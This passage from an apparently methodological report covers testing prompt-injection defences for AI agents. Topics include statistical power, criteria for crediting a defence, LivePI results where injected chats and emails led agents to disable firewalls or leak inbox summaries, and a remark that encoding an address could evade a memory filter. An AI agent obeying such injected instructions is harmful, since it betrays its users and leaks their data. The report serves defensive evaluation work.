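The model's exact version matters too. In Leong's tests, the attack succeeded in 1 of 10 runs on GPT-5 and 10 of 10 on GPT-5.1. Results under one model name can vary by date. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in none of 10 runs one day and 8 of 30 the next, although that difference could be chance. A tester who can't fix the version of a hosted model should run the defended and undefended cases over the same period, in mixed order.

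### Which models and which tasks

The set of models should include the one the operator uses and at least one that is susceptible to the attacks, so that the defence has something to prevent. The model on which the attacks were developed also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models transferred to others at rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks from vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. Attacks collected on a weak model may therefore succeed too rarely on a strong one to show whether a defence helps.

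Testers should make the same comparison, with and without the defence, on legitimate tasks, and decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable. Aljumaily and colleagues set a limit of 10 percentage points, then tested their strictest gate together with marked text and a detector. On the smaller model, the task completion rate was 6 points lower with this combination than with no defence, with a 95% interval from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 9. The result fails the limit because the interval includes losses greater than 10 points, though it doesn't establish that the true loss was that large. The researchers had planned 104 attack-free runs per defence but made 78, which widened the interval.

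Some of the legitimate tasks should contain harmless text that resembles an instruction. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains how to tell what the model did with such text. In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document that includes a question about which state Stanford University is in. If the answer names California, the model obeyed the embedded question. If Stanford appears in the list, the model treated the question as data. If neither appears, the model ignored text it needed for the task.

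Tests of this kind showed that SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, which have nearly equal ASRs, differ widely in how much of the input they ignore.

### When a reduction can be credited to the defence

Even with these controls, something other than the defence may differ between the defended and undefended runs. Leong proposes a Defence Attribution Validity Criterion, which allows a tester to claim an effect only if two conditions hold:

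- **Baseline reproduction.** Without the defence, the attack works again after independent restarts of the test environment.
- **Pre-activation equivalence.** The defended and undefended runs show no systematic difference before the defence first acts.

The criterion came out of tests of a filter that removes unauthorised email addresses and forwarding instructions from saved memories when the agent recalls them. Until then, runs with and without the filter should be the same. On one version of GLM-4.7-Flash, the filter appeared to cut the ASR from 100% to 0%. But in the first session, the undefended agent had made four calls to save a memory, and the defended agent only one. Filtering couldn't have caused this difference, because it hadn't started yet, and whatever caused it might also explain the drop in ASR. Turning on the filter had also added an unused tool to the agent's list. Leong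 suggests this tool may have caused similar differences on other models, but didn't test this.

Qwen3.5-122B failed the other condition. Its runs matched until the filter acted, and the filter then cut the ASR from 100% to 0%. But after the machine was restarted, the attack failed in all five runs without the filter, although the model's weights, the prompts and the software version were the same. Leong couldn't find the cause. If an attack stops working for unknown reasons, a later ASR of 0% can't be credited to the defence.

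Only three of the nine models met both criteria. On those three, the filter cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, with 40 runs in each condition.

These models ran locally with random sampling turned off, so the tester can reasonably expect identical behaviour with and without the defence until it acts. Hosted models vary between runs, so the tester can only compare how often each action occurs before that point. A stricter option is to save the agent's state just before the defence acts and continue from it both with and without the defence. Neither option works for a warning in the system prompt, which can affect the model from the start. The tester has to randomly assign runs to include or omit the warning.

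The criterion is about cause rather than the strength of the attack, so a defence can meet both conditions and still fail against an attacker who adapts. Leong expects that encoding the address would get past this filter.

### LivePI as a worked case

LivePI, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, shows how much of a robustness claim a live study with one defended model can support. They ran the agent software OpenClaw on a real server, with working email, chat, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under test accounts. The 169 attacks have five goals, such as turning off the firewall or sending a summary of the inbox to an outsider. The defence checks text for known attack patterns before the model reads it, and a gate then allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a human to review.

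The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Where the attack was placed | Attacks | Successes, no defence | Successes, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Email | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Local document | 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Code repository | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 169 | 46 | 0 |

None of the 169 attacks succeeded with the defence. That result is informative because 46 of them succeeded without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The other 123 failed even without the defence, so they provide little evidence of what it prevents. They include all 50 attacks in web tutorials. Ten of those succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a defended run with Gemini would test the defence against web-tutorial attacks, which this run couldn't do. An oracle run would test the gate on all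 the attacks that work through tool calls.

The 46 successes also amount to fewer than 46 separate findings. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on all five models, apparently in large part because OpenClaw passed other group members' messages to the model with the same label as its owner's messages. Testing the models alone would have missed this fault in the agent software.

Zhao and colleagues wrote seven policy rules for the sensitive resources in this environment, and they describe the defence as targeted at LivePI's attacks. The 3/n limit for independent draws therefore doesn't apply to the result of zero successful attacks. Calls held for review were also counted as stopped attacks, which assumes that the reviewer would reject them.

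The gate rarely interrupted harmless tool calls, but the study doesn't compare the number of tasks completed with and without the defence.

The study supports the claim that, in this deployment, the two layers together stopped every tested attack that GPT-5.3-Codex had carried out without them. Showing which layer was responsible would require runs with each layer alone. To support a claim about other models, researchers would need to run those models with the defences in place.

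### How many attacks are enough?

The number of attacks needed depends on the size of the reduction the tester wants to detect. Let p₁ be the ASR without the defence, p₂ the ASR with it, and p̄ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of independent attacks in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

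Detecting a fall in attack success rate from 60% to 35% takes about 62 attacks per condition. In Shaw's audit, the most that any defence could have achieved on GPT-5.6 Terra was a fall from 2.3% to 0%. Detecting that takes about 336 attacks per condition, and Shaw's benchmark had 43.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable near zero. Fisher's exact test suits small counts, and it requires at least six successes against none to reach the 5% level. With 336 attacks and a true rate of 2.3%, there is about a 78% chance that six or more succeed, so the formula's estimate is close in this case. Finding stronger attacks or adding a more susceptible model would usually be more efficient than running hundreds of attacks that nearly always fail.

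In the matched design, both conditions use the same attacks, so the tester can compare the results attack by attack and count only the attacks whose result changed. This often takes fewer attacks than the formula gives.

Repeating the same scenarios adds less information than the number of runs implies. If a tester runs k scenarios m times each, the effective number of independent trials is

n_effective = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

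Here ρ is the within-scenario correlation. It is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. Ten repeats of 43 scenarios make 430 runs, but with ρ = 0.5 they give only as much information as about 78 independent trials. No number of repeats would raise that above 43/0.5, or 86. To reach 336 effective trials, the tester would need 185 scenarios with ten repeats each, or 336 scenarios run once.

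Leong's main experiment comprised 5,040 runs on nine models, but nearly every combination of model and defence gave the same result in all 40 repeats. Leong therefore puts the effective number of independent observations closer to nine than to 5,040.

### Success by number of attempts

An attacker who can try again may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But an average of 2% could also mean that the attack always works in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, so 50 attempts would still succeed in only 2% of scenarios. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so a claim about persistent attackers needs results for repeated attempts.

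Anthropic reports such results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety tests. The security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped build the benchmark, but Anthropic reported the figures itself. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rates.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
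| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

As with Claude Opus 4.5, attack success rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between developers is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models through public services that may have had them.

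The same card shows that the apparent benefit of a defence can depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. On Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 17.44% to 4.11%, a reduction of 76%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 26, a reduction of 32%. The smaller reduction matters more to an operator whose attackers can keep trying. On Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the probes cut the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4.

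This attacker had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so the results for Opus 5 measure how well attacks transfer to it rather than its resistance to an attacker trained against it.

Results also differ by setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with up to 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

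When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, only Anthropic gave attack success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one type of system, and VentureBeat found no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta.

### A ladder of claims

Calling a defence "robust" can mean several things, from a narrow claim about a gate to a broad one about a product in use. Each claim needs different evidence.

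| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The gate blocks these actions | Send each listed call to the real gate with its exact arguments, and send legitimate calls as well |
| These attacks fail whatever the model does | Run them through a worst-case oracle and check the conditions of the upper bound, or prove it for a stated class of models |
| The defence helps this model | Run the same attacks on the live model with and without the defence, confirm delivery, reproduce the undefended weakness, and use enough independent attacks |
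| The defence helps across models | Repeat the comparison on several model families, including a susceptible model, and report each model separately |
| The defence withstands informed attackers | Let attackers who know the defence search for ways around it, and report success by number of attempts within a stated budget |
| The defence works in deployment | Monitor the real product over time, with a way to detect successful attacks and a record of the work it blocks |

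The claims further down the table don't always imply those above them. For example, a gate may support the claim that attacks fail whatever the model does, yet add no protection for a model that already refuses them. A warning in the prompt can never support that claim, even if it helps every model tested.

The number of models tested limits the evidence that a defence works across models, however many attacks each model faces. Suppose a defence clearly helps all five models in a study. Even if those five were drawn at random from all models, the result would be compatible with a defence that helps only 55% of models, since such a defence would help all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Real samples are not random and often include several models from the same family, as in Leong's main experiment, where six of the nine were Qwen models.

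Attackers who know how the defence works should search for harmful actions that it permits if it is a gate, and for wording that persuades the model if it is a model-side defence. If the search fails, the claim of robustness covers only attackers with similar budgets and methods.

Finding no successful attacks on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model is robust in deployment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent draws from the attacks that users face, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be 2.3% per scenario. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people could attack the model directly. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that their test accounts are no substitute for long-term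 measurement across different organisations.

Such measurement also requires a way to detect successful attacks. In the vendor-checklist case, the user sees only a completed checklist, so an operator who relied on user complaints would record no attack even if the bank details had been stolen.
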